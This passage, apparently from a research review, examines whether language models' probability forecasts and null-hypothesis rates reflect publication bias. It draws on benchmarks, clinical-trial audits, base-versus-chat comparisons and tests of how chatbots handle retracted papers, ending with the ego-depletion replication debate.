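For each hypothesis, a model reads the results of up to 16 other experiments and gives the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. The drug and gene-dependency results come from large screens that keep every measurement, so few null results go unreported. The genetic associations come from a catalogue of published findings, nearly all of them significant. In each group, the hidden experiment supports half of the hypotheses. For most of the others it had a null result, and for some it found the opposite effect.

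Igoe and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the hypothesis is supported and 0 if it isn't, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288, both slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

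Yet when given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, the models rated the supported one higher about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. Their probabilities were too low overall for a set in which half of the hypotheses were supported.

### Why a balanced test penalises a low prior

Outside the benchmark, far fewer than half of such hypotheses hold up. Only about 9% of measurements in the drug data were significant, and about 9.7% of the pairs in the dependency data were real dependencies. A forecaster that starts from those rates will look too pessimistic on a test where half the hypotheses hold up, even if it interprets the evidence perfectly.

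Suppose 10% of hypotheses are true, and the evidence is favourable for 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. Favourable evidence then multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. If half of the hypotheses were true, the same evidence would raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%.

| | 10% of hypotheses true | 50% of hypotheses true |
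|---|---|---|
| Correct probability after favourable evidence | 31% | 80% |
| Correct probability after unfavourable evidence | 3% | 20% |
| Brier score of a forecaster who assumes 10% | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Brier score of a forecaster who assumes 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of always stating the true rate | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The forecaster that assumes 10% beats a constant guess in the first setting and loses to it in the second, even though it ranks hypotheses equally well in both. Igoe and colleagues found this pattern for the leading models.

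Their results for each kind of hypothesis fit this account. On the drug data, the average gap between a stated probability and the share of such hypotheses that held up was 33 percentage points for both models. If the stated probabilities were consistently too low, they averaged about 17%, the same as the forecaster who assumes 10% would average on a balanced set. On the genetic catalogue, where a low prior makes less sense because most entries are positive, the gap fell to 8 points for Claude Opus 5 and 18 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

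But a low prior can't be the whole explanation. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the rankings got worse. The models also changed their probabilities in response to evidence by more than the outcomes justified.

The low forecasts may not reflect what models learned from the literature, either. In the drug data, 88% of the experimental results in the prompts were inconclusive, so a model could have inferred from the prompt that positive results were rare. The benchmark shows that models can expect many null results when the prompt contains many, but it is much weaker evidence of what they expect when given only a description of a planned study.

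Models don't give low probabilities on every task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model's estimates of its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures averaged 62%, but it solved 10% of them. Forecasting its own success at mathematics differs from forecasting an experiment's result, but the contrast is a reason not to call models generally optimistic or pessimistic.

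### Training on a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one. As *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes, it penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. If a hypothesis has a probability q of being supported and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

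q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This expected loss is smallest when the forecast matches the true probability (p = q). Training on the plain distance between forecast and outcome would instead teach a model to exaggerate. For a hypothesis with a 70% chance, the expected distance is 0.42 if the model states 70%, but only 0.30 if it states 100%.

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a reward of 1 minus the squared error of its stated probability. Its Brier score improved from 0.334 to 0.193 without reasoning and from 0.297 to 0.207 with reasoning. Another version, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing one, was trained on cross-entropy, also a proper scoring rule, and reached 0.177.

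Much of the trained models' advantage over the leading models came from using a better range of probabilities. The researchers rescaled every model's forecasts with a simple formula fitted to known outcomes, which improved Claude Opus 5 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.206, compared with 0.171 for the best trained model. The remaining gap reflects the trained model's better ranking.

The team also trained the direct-output version on two kinds of hypothesis and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over because all three sets are balanced. A model could be well calibrated on the third set just by learning that half of the hypotheses are supported.

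A forecaster that learned to assume 50% of hypotheses are true would do badly in a laboratory where only 10% are. In the worked example, it would state 80% after favourable evidence when the correct figure is 31%, and its Brier score would be 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from always answering 10%. Calibration training can therefore make a model expect too few null results if the training set has a smaller share of them than the work the model will be used for.

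### Clinical trials and their recorded failures

Clinical trials offer a test closer to real use, because sponsors register them in advance and the registry also lists those that stop early. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, audited forecasts for 675 phase 3 cancer trials, the large late-stage trials that usually precede drug approval. All began after 2015, and 75.4% ran to completion. Four models estimated each trial's probability of completion from its registry record, with the title and registration number removed.

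The average forecasts were all somewhat lower than the actual rate:

| Model | Average forecast of completion | Actual completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75.4% |

The models expected too many failures on these trials, but a completed trial can still find that the drug does nothing, and a trial can stop for reasons unrelated to the drug. Among the 434 stopped trials in the wider dataset, the stated reason was trouble recruiting patients for 28.1%, business, funding or administrative reasons for 16.6%, and efficacy or futility for only 15.7%. Futility means that the trial had little chance of showing a benefit. The sample also includes only trials with posted results, so it leaves out those whose sponsors never reported any.

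The scores were inflated partly by leakage, where the input contains information from after the outcome. When a trial stops, the registry replaces its planned enrolment with the number of patients who had joined. The median stopped trial had enrolled 47% of its planned patients, compared with 102% for completed trials. Ranking trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone placed a completed trial above a stopped one about 76% of the time. Ranking them by planned enrolment alone did slightly worse than chance.

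A second cause was that the models had learned about many of the trials in training. Even without seeing the title, enrolment or registration number, they could supply the exact eight-digit number for 43% to 69% of trials. Fezzi then gave them only the number and title, and they ranked the trials almost as well as when they had the design. Their recall was skewed towards failure, and 30% to 53% of the trials that a model reported as terminated had in fact been completed.

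Researchers often guard against memorisation by testing on the cases with the most recently posted results, but that didn't work here because sponsors post results long after a trial ends. Every trial in the set had finished collecting its main data before Claude's training data ended. Fezzi therefore assembled 136 other trials that the registry first listed as completed or terminated after 1 December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data ended. When the models weren't given enrolment figures, Claude's ranking accuracy fell from 90% on the original trials to 72% on the new ones, and GPT-5.5's fell from 84% to 65%. The other two models were not clearly better than chance.

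Ranking accuracy, like correlation, doesn't depend on scale, so a model can rank trials well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Fezzi knew of no earlier study of trial outcomes that reported a Brier score or compared stated probabilities with actual frequencies. In her audit, DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 obtained by predicting the completion rate of older trials for every trial. The other three models scored between 0.101 and 0.130, but their records included the leaked enrolment figures, and they may have recalled the trials.

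Lee's proposal to ask models for the hidden results of completed trials would measure the right outcome. But the trials would need to have ended after the model's training cutoff. Otherwise, a model that expects too many positive results could still score well by having memorized which trials failed.

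## Whether the training corpus is the cause

Even if such a test found that models expect too many successes, it would not show that they learned this from journals. Text in general may lean towards good outcomes, in advice columns and business stories as much as in science. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people may like encouragement. The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. Each explanation makes different predictions:

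| Possible cause | Base models, before post-training | Questions outside science | Differences between scientific fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication bias | Already too optimistic | Little effect | Larger errors where selection is stronger |
| Optimism in text generally | Already too optimistic | Similar effect | No link to publication bias |
| Post-training that rewards agreeable answers | Less optimistic or neutral | Similar effect | No link to publication bias |
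| Wording of the question | Changes with the wording | Changes with the wording | No link to publication bias |

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a general tilt by asking models about the same situation twice. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before a final exam, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. One prompt asks for the probability that the student passes, and a separate prompt asks for the probability that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100. The benchmark's score, called skew, is

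skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave 72 for passing and 20 for not passing, so its skew on this pair was 72 − (100 − 20) = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

Sixteen models from eight companies answered 60 such scenarios, with each question repeated five to ten times. Fourteen models had a positive average skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 despite its −8 on the exam. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages.

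The labels are misleading, though, because the formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats success and failure alike. A model that gave every doubtful venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would be very optimistic but score zero. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a startup rated at 70% for success and 15% for failure, has a skew of −15, which counts as pessimistic.

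Averaging a model's two implied chances of success, P(success) and 100 − P(failure), gives a better estimate of what it expects. Cho and Koshiyama give the figures for six models from a smaller run. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 49.8 for success and 56.4 for failure, so it counts as optimistic, with a skew of about +6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.4 and 48.9, so it counts as pessimistic. Yet the average implied chance of success is about 47% for both models, and between 46% and 51% for all six. Because the scenarios are invented, nobody can say whether that is too high.

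A positive skew shows that a model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question names. This tendency could distort scientific forecasts because people usually ask whether a treatment will work. Also asking whether it will fail, then averaging the two implied probabilities of success, would remove much of the error.

### Base rates, warnings and wording

Cho and Koshiyama also wrote 15 control questions that state the probability outright, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model showed zero skew on these questions. The skew appears only when a model has to estimate the probability itself, which suggests that a prompt about a planned trial should include the success rate of similar registered trials. But a forecaster would still have to adjust that rate for the trial in question, and the control questions required no such adjustment.

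A warning helped less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its +10.0 skew. The two figures are not directly comparable, since lowering both answers by 3.6 points would reduce the skew by 7.2. The skew stayed positive. They tried the warning only on this model.

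Changing the question had a much larger effect. Cho and Koshiyama ran a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. Six of the models skewed negative when asked how strongly they would recommend going ahead or holding back, but all seven skewed positive when asked how important the opportunities and risks were. GPT-5.4 scored −37.4 on the first question and +21.1 on the second, a wider gap than the one between the highest- and lowest-scoring models on the main test.

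### The same models before and after post-training

To find out what post-training contributes, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the chat versions built from them. Each pair has the same architecture and the same pretraining:

| Model | Skew of base model | Skew of chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
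| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models, made by Alibaba, and raised it in all four Llama models, made by Meta. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Alibaba's training rewards truthfulness more and Meta's rewards helpfulness more, but they have not tested this.

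If pretraining text gave every model the same tilt, the base models should share it. Six of them have a positive skew and five have a negative one, with an average skew of −1.5. Some of these figures are unreliable because base models often fail to follow the requested format. The two larger Llama base models gave usable answers about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%.

The results provide little evidence about publication bias in particular. The scenarios concern exams, shops, exercise routines, local policies and office projects, and the closest to research are a journal submission and a thesis defence. A model could have learned badly skewed expectations about drug trials and still show no skew on these questions.

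Post-training can strongly change the probabilities a model states, so an assistant's optimism is weak evidence about its training corpus. Models can also be overconfident about things that journals don't select, such as their own performance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models kept predicting success on more than half of their tasks even when the prompt showed that they had failed half of the earlier ones.

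### Null hypotheses from base models

Bao and colleagues, who found that models propose null hypotheses far less often than scientists do, made a similar comparison using scientific questions from their sample of 2026 journal articles. They gave the questions to three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests. If post-training were the main reason models propose so few nulls, the base models should propose many more than the tuned versions. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71.1% fewer nulls than its base model, and the tuned version of Ministral-3B proposed 91.0% fewer, but the tuned version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

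The OLMo result is evidence against post-training being the only cause, because post-training left that model's number of null results almost unchanged. If OLMo stayed under the 0.35% ceiling that Bao and colleagues report for the models in this sample, its 3% difference amounts to at most about one article in 10,000. Post-training removed most of the null results in the other two models, so it may well be the larger cause there.

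These percentages are relative, so the conclusion depends on how many nulls the base models proposed. If the tuned Ministral's rate were at the 0.35% ceiling, the base model's rate would be 3.9%, well above the human rate of about 1.0%, and there would be no shortage from pretraining to explain. If the tuned model's rate were a tenth of the ceiling, the base model's would be 0.39%, and post-training would have deepened an existing shortage.

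A shortage of nulls in base models would not prove that publication bias caused it. Bao and colleagues mention another possibility, that models learn rare patterns of reasoning poorly and so lose some of the few nulls in the corpus. The prompt could also matter, because it asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible". A model that had correctly learned how hard null results are to publish might leave them out because they don't fit that request. Asking for the hypothesis most likely to be true would be a fairer test.

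Qwen3-4B appears in both comparisons. Post-training moved its skew 15.9 points in the direction that Cho and Koshiyama call pessimistic, but also removed most of the model's null hypotheses. If post-training only raised or lowered a single trait of optimism, it would not produce both results.

### Lee's proposed tests

In an April 2026 paper, Lee reduces the argument about publication bias to two propositions: language models inherit the positive bias of the literature, and well-organised data on failures corrects it. He proposes an experiment to test each but reports no results of his own.

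To test for the inherited bias, Lee would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show several models only what was known at the start, and ask for the probability of success. He expects the models to give "systematically higher success probabilities" to trials that failed. The test needs a more precise standard, because even a perfect forecaster gives failed trials some chance of success. If 40% of trials succeed and nothing in the descriptions distinguishes them from the rest, the right forecast is 40% for every trial, including the failures. It would be more useful to compare the average forecast with the share of all the trials that succeeded.

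Nobody appears to have published this experiment as Lee designed it. Fezzi's audit of cancer trials comes closest, and the models it tested erred in the opposite direction, expecting too few trials to finish. A trial can finish without succeeding, but Fezzi also rescored the forecasts on a narrower set of 541 trials, of which 94.1% had finished and the rest had stopped explicitly for lack of efficacy. All four models' probabilities scored worse than a constant forecast until she rescaled them, as would happen if the forecasts were too low.

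Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, built a better set of questions from drug trials whose results first became public after a fixed date. They searched the web, news, company reports and medical databases for earlier mentions of the results and dropped any trial that had one. Most of the questions ask whether the treatment did significantly better than the comparison on a particular outcome. On questions of this kind from trials reported after August 2025, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 73.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the positive and negative cases, so it doesn't show whether a model predicts success too often. Wang and colleagues could check this by counting the predicted successes in the same answers. The set can't remove publication bias completely, because it leaves out trials whose sponsors never release results.

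Lee's experiment on failure data would give models one of five prompts: no extra material, related successful trials, related failed trials, both kinds of trial, or both kinds with the causes of failure. The causes fall into three classes: flawed methods, null results from sound studies, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two applies. He expects forecasts to be worse with successful trials alone than with no extra material, and best with both kinds of trial and the causes of failure.

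Wang and colleagues tried something similar by giving models about 15 comparable completed trials with their results. The gains were small and inconsistent. For trials reported after August 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy in predicting whether a trial met its goal rose from 57.9% to 62.7%, while GPT-5's fell from 58.2% to 55.6%. The models often overlooked small differences in design between the old trials and the new one. Wang and colleagues did not compare successful trials with failed ones, so Lee's main prediction remains untested.

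Even if Lee's experiment clearly succeeded, it would be weak evidence that the training corpus is the cause, because he puts the failures in the prompt. A model made too optimistic by post-training could improve just as much from reading about them.

### Comparing fields

Lee's most direct test of the cause compares medical fields. If models overestimate success because they were trained on journals, their errors should be larger in fields with more publication bias. Suppose 30% of studies succeed in each of two fields. A model that copied the published record would overestimate success by 26 points in a field where positive studies are three times as likely to be published as null ones, and by 62 points in a field where they are 26 times as likely. Post-training that raised every forecast by 10 points would produce the same error in both fields.

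Lee would measure each field's published share of positive results and its actual success rate from trial registries. If the index of publication bias is simply the gap between the two, the test can succeed for the wrong reason. In this invented example, a model forecasts 60% for every field and has learned nothing about any of them:

| Field | Published as positive | Actually successful | Publication bias index | Model's error |
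|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60 points | +30 points |
| B | 90% | 50% | 40 points | +10 points |
| C | 90% | 70% | 20 points | −10 points |

The index and the error are perfectly correlated because both subtract the actual success rate. To avoid this, researchers could track which registered trials are published, then divide the probability of publication for positive results by the probability for null results. This ratio doesn't depend on how many trials succeed. They would also need to compare many fields and account for other differences between them, such as trial size.

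### How often a claim appears

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model recalls simple facts more reliably the more often they appear in its training corpus, and that this pattern emerges early in pretraining. This is only a correlation, since common facts may also be easier to learn.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a controlled experiment. The researchers started each run from the same model and trained its last few layers on 4,000 sentences, varying only how often each of two candidates appeared with certain keywords. In all nine runs, showing the model one candidate more often increased its preference for that candidate. Because this was extra training on a finished model, it does not show how strong the effect is in pretraining.

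In the mathematics experiments with small models, Krestnikov also varied the ratio of correct solutions to solutions that followed a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model rated the false solution more probable in 72% of pairs. When 80% were false, this rose to 90% of pairs. Random errors had less influence. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution received about 36% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the solutions.

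*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that four language models trained on conflicting facts kept both versions, with nearly equal probabilities. For GPT-2 XL, the averages were 0.43 and 0.41. A model could likewise keep both a finding and its failed replication, and which one it repeats might then depend on the prompt.

None of these experiments tests the kind of learning through which publication bias would affect a model's forecasts. They test the effect of repeating a particular claim, whereas a model forecasting a new trial has to generalise a success rate from thousands of studies of other treatments.

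### A controlled pretraining experiment

Nobody appears to have run the decisive experiment, which would be to train identical models on corpora that differ only in their share of null results. The models would then forecast the results of registered studies whose outcomes they could not have seen.

Unpublished results have no text to add to a corpus, but researchers could remove positive papers instead. In the earlier example, journals published 270 positive studies and 140 null ones, although only 30% of all studies were positive. One corpus would keep 200 of these papers at random, about 132 positive and 68 null. The other would keep all 140 null papers and 60 positive ones, restoring the true rate of 30%. Both models would train on the same number of papers. The researchers would have to match the papers on field and sample size. They would also have to remove reviews and news stories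 about the dropped studies, or the models could still learn the missing positive results from them.

If a model simply copied its corpus, its average forecast would be 66% after training on the skewed corpus and 30% after training on the corrected one, a difference of 36 points. If the average forecasts for planned trials were instead 60% and 51%, the 9-point difference would mean that a quarter of the skew in the corpus had reached the forecasts. Because both models answer the same questions, trial outcomes are needed only to find out which model is closer to the truth. With 400 independent trials and a success rate of about 42%, chance would typically move the observed rate by 2.5 points, so an average overestimate of 10 points would be easy to detect.

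The same design could separate the possible causes. The researchers would test both models as base models, then give them identical post-training and test them again. If post-training raised both forecasts equally, it would be adding optimism beyond what came from the corpus. If it closed the gap between them, it would be overriding what the models had learned from the corpus. Asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate prompts would show the effect of wording.

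Pretraining several large models for this purpose would be expensive. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method for models whose developers release their training data and saved intermediate versions (checkpoints). Researchers choose test questions, find the relevant documents in one stretch of the training data, edit them, and retrain from the checkpoint just before that stretch. Nadkarni and colleagues used this method to study factual knowledge and gender bias. Their results support the idea that how often terms appear together affects what models learn, but the documents they could identify as relevant did not fully explain what the models had learned.

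If training starts from a late checkpoint, a small effect from correcting the corpus is hard to interpret. The model has already read a lot of literature skewed by publication bias, so the result could mean either that the corpus matters little or that the correction came too late. Starting from an early checkpoint would reduce this problem but take more compute. Very small models would take less, but they may forecast trials too poorly for a change in the corpus to show.

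## How models treat retracted and non-replicated findings

Retractions offer a simpler way to test whether a model's answers reflect a correction. Journals retract papers on known dates, so researchers can ask a model about a paper's status and check the answer against the retraction notice.

A language model can learn a retracted finding without learning that it was retracted. The retraction notice is a short, separate document that often appears years after the paper. By then the paper exists in many copies, and other researchers and journalists have described its findings as sound. If a model's training data ended before the notice appeared, the model can't have learned of the retraction in training.

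Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers used to train language models. The corpus contained about 12,200 of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus. This estimate relies on an AI model's reading, which no person checked. The corpus leaves out almost all reference lists, where citations of a retracted paper sometimes have "RETRACTED" before its title.

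Later papers rarely mention that work they cite has been retracted. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, though the median number of such citations was only one. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that only 5.4% of post-retraction citations to 7,813 retracted biomedical papers acknowledged the retraction. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) describes the same problem on Wikipedia, where an editor may cite a paper before it is retracted, and the citation then misleads readers if nobody updates the article.

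Many publishers stamp "RETRACTED" across each page of a retracted paper's PDF, but the stamp can get lost when software extracts the text. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay reports uploading a stamped PDF to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, and all three summarised the paper without a warning. Copies saved before the retraction have no stamp. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a research tool called SciSpace that had kept such a copy of a breast cancer paper. When asked whether the paper had been retracted, SciSpace replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

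### Asking models about well-known retractions

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they could use only what they had learned in training. The test favoured them, because the articles had attracted unusual attention on social media and the retractions all came at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

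The models still described most of the retracted articles as not retracted. The error rate was 82% for OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 70B. All three correctly identified the same 14 articles as retracted. Independent answers at these error rates would be expected to produce less than one such match, so some retractions had clearly affected what the models learned in training. Even when the models identified a retraction, they often got the details wrong. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma gave data fabrication as a reason, but the journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

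Thelwall also asked the three models about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals, this time supplying the full text. In total, the models answered correctly 48,977 times and falsely claimed a retraction 55 times. Nearly 47,000 other responses were missing or unusable.

Both results are consistent with models answering "not retracted" by default. A program that always gave that answer would make no mistakes on the sound articles and miss all 161 retracted ones, and the models did only a little better. The default is reasonable for a paper picked at random, because journals now retract about two in every 1,000 papers a year, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). At that rate, the same program would be right about 99.8% of the time.

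But the answer tells the user almost nothing. Working from titles and abstracts, the models recognised an average of 15% of the retracted articles and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the sound ones. If 2 papers in 1,000 are retracted, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Model's answer | Chance that the paper is retracted |
|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.20% |
| "Not retracted" | 0.17% |
| "Retracted" | about 35% |

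The 35% is probably too high for ordinary papers, whose retractions get less publicity than the ones in this test. Users can't tell in advance which claims of retraction are false, so Thelwall's suggestion that people can safely ignore false claims doesn't help them. Looking a paper up takes a minute, which is worthwhile when a warning raises the chance of retraction this much.

When Thelwall asked the same models whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, they answered yes for most articles in every journal, and Gemma did so for at least 97%. A spot check of 30 articles found only two claimed errors that seemed plausible and might matter. The default therefore doesn't come from a general trust in published work, and the models evidently don't connect errors with retraction. When they described a retracted article as sound, their stated reason was often that nothing in the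 title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if the question were about the supplied text.

A label in that text makes a difference. Thelwall's comparison set mistakenly included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models got eight of the nine answers about them right. Gracia found a similar effect with European Union laws that contained officially corrected errors. Five models chose the corrected passage over the original 53% of the time when neither was labeled. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time.

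A model may still endorse retracted findings when they aren't labelled as retracted. Thelwall (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, asked ChatGPT whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true. It answered positively about two thirds of the time.

### How far live checking helps

A chatbot with web access can check whether a paper has been retracted, but it doesn't always do so. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT recommended a paper by the former Cornell food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017.

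They also asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a molecule that helps regulate the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Of that paper's 529 citations, 60 came after the retraction. If 5.4% of those 60 acknowledged the retraction, the rate Hsiao and Schneider found, about three of the 529 citing papers would mention it. These two examples were hand-picked, so they show that the failure still happens but not how often.

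Larger tests from 2025 give rates, though for older systems. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that…?" The AI Incident Database reproduces an article about a smaller test, in which MIT Technology Review questioned four research tools about the subjects of 21 retracted papers:

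| Test | System | Retracted papers used in answers | Retraction mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 |
| Yao and colleagues | Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 |
| MIT Technology Review | Consensus | 18 of 21 | 0 |
| MIT Technology Review | Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 of 21 | 0 |
| MIT Technology Review | Perplexity | 11 of 21 | 0 |
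| MIT Technology Review | Elicit | 5 of 21 | 0 |

ChatGPT-4o mentioned the retraction for 62% of the retracted papers it used, and Grok 3 for 46%. Both rates are far above the 12% to 18% for Thelwall's offline models, but the papers and questions were different, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of searching. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the low count doesn't show that it avoids retracted papers. None of the three models wrongly called any of 20 sound papers retracted.

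For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025, asking each one five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The first question asked for a general overview of the topic, and the last asked whether the journal had retracted the article and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles, followed by Claude with 7. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't answer all five correctly for any article. Under the strict scoring, a reply that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

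Chatbots also do poorly when asked to screen a whole bibliography for retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt and 50 of his that had not been retracted. Repeating the same prompt could produce a different answer.

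Whether a tool catches a retraction depends largely on where it searches. Tay tested a paper whose retraction had attracted almost no discussion. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web, found a Retraction Watch post about it. Ai2 ScholarQA had flagged a more famous retraction in an earlier test but missed this one, possibly because it relies on discussion of a study in later papers. Undermind flagged the obscure retraction but missed the famous one. It succeeded when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

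Checking every paper against a list of retractions is more dependable than relying on a search to find the notice. After Consensus added retraction data from several sources, the number of retracted papers it cited in MIT Technology Review's test fell from 18 to 5. But no single list is complete. Enago's *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them* cites a study of 49,924 publications that at least one of four major databases marked as retracted. Only 3% were marked as retracted in all four, no doubt partly because the databases cover different journals.

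### Findings without a formal mark

Findings that failed to replicate usually have no notice to look up, and they are far more common than retracted ones. Journals retract about 2 papers in 1,000, while about half of the papers that SCORE tested in the social and behavioural sciences did not replicate. If that rate held across those fields, about 500 papers in 1,000 would fail a replication, and nobody has tried to replicate most of them.

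A retracted or non-replicated finding may still be true. In Gracia's data, 27% of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, but 11% cited plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication, and a plagiarised finding can be correct. A failed replication may have missed a real effect. A model can report a retraction as a fact with a date, but for a disputed finding it has to weigh the original study against the later ones.

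### Ego depletion

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use, an effect they called ego depletion. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment. One group starts with a task that demands self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, while the other does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task that needs self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

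The published evidence looked strong. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016), two researchers who worked on the main meta-analysis recall that it found an average effect of d = 0.62. Another team found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. After correcting for this, the team estimated an effect close to zero.

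Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a preregistered replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. According to Mindset Online's *Roy Baumeister’s willpower research was the most cited in psychology*, the effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The upper end of that interval is less than a quarter of the published average.

Defenders of the theory replied that the first task hadn't depleted anyone. In the original version, participants get used to crossing out every letter *e* in a text, then have to resist the habit when the rules change. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that the replication left out the habit-building stage. Unsafe Science's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* cites a reanalysis by Dang to argue that the replication barely tested the theory and that its data "sort of" supported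 it.

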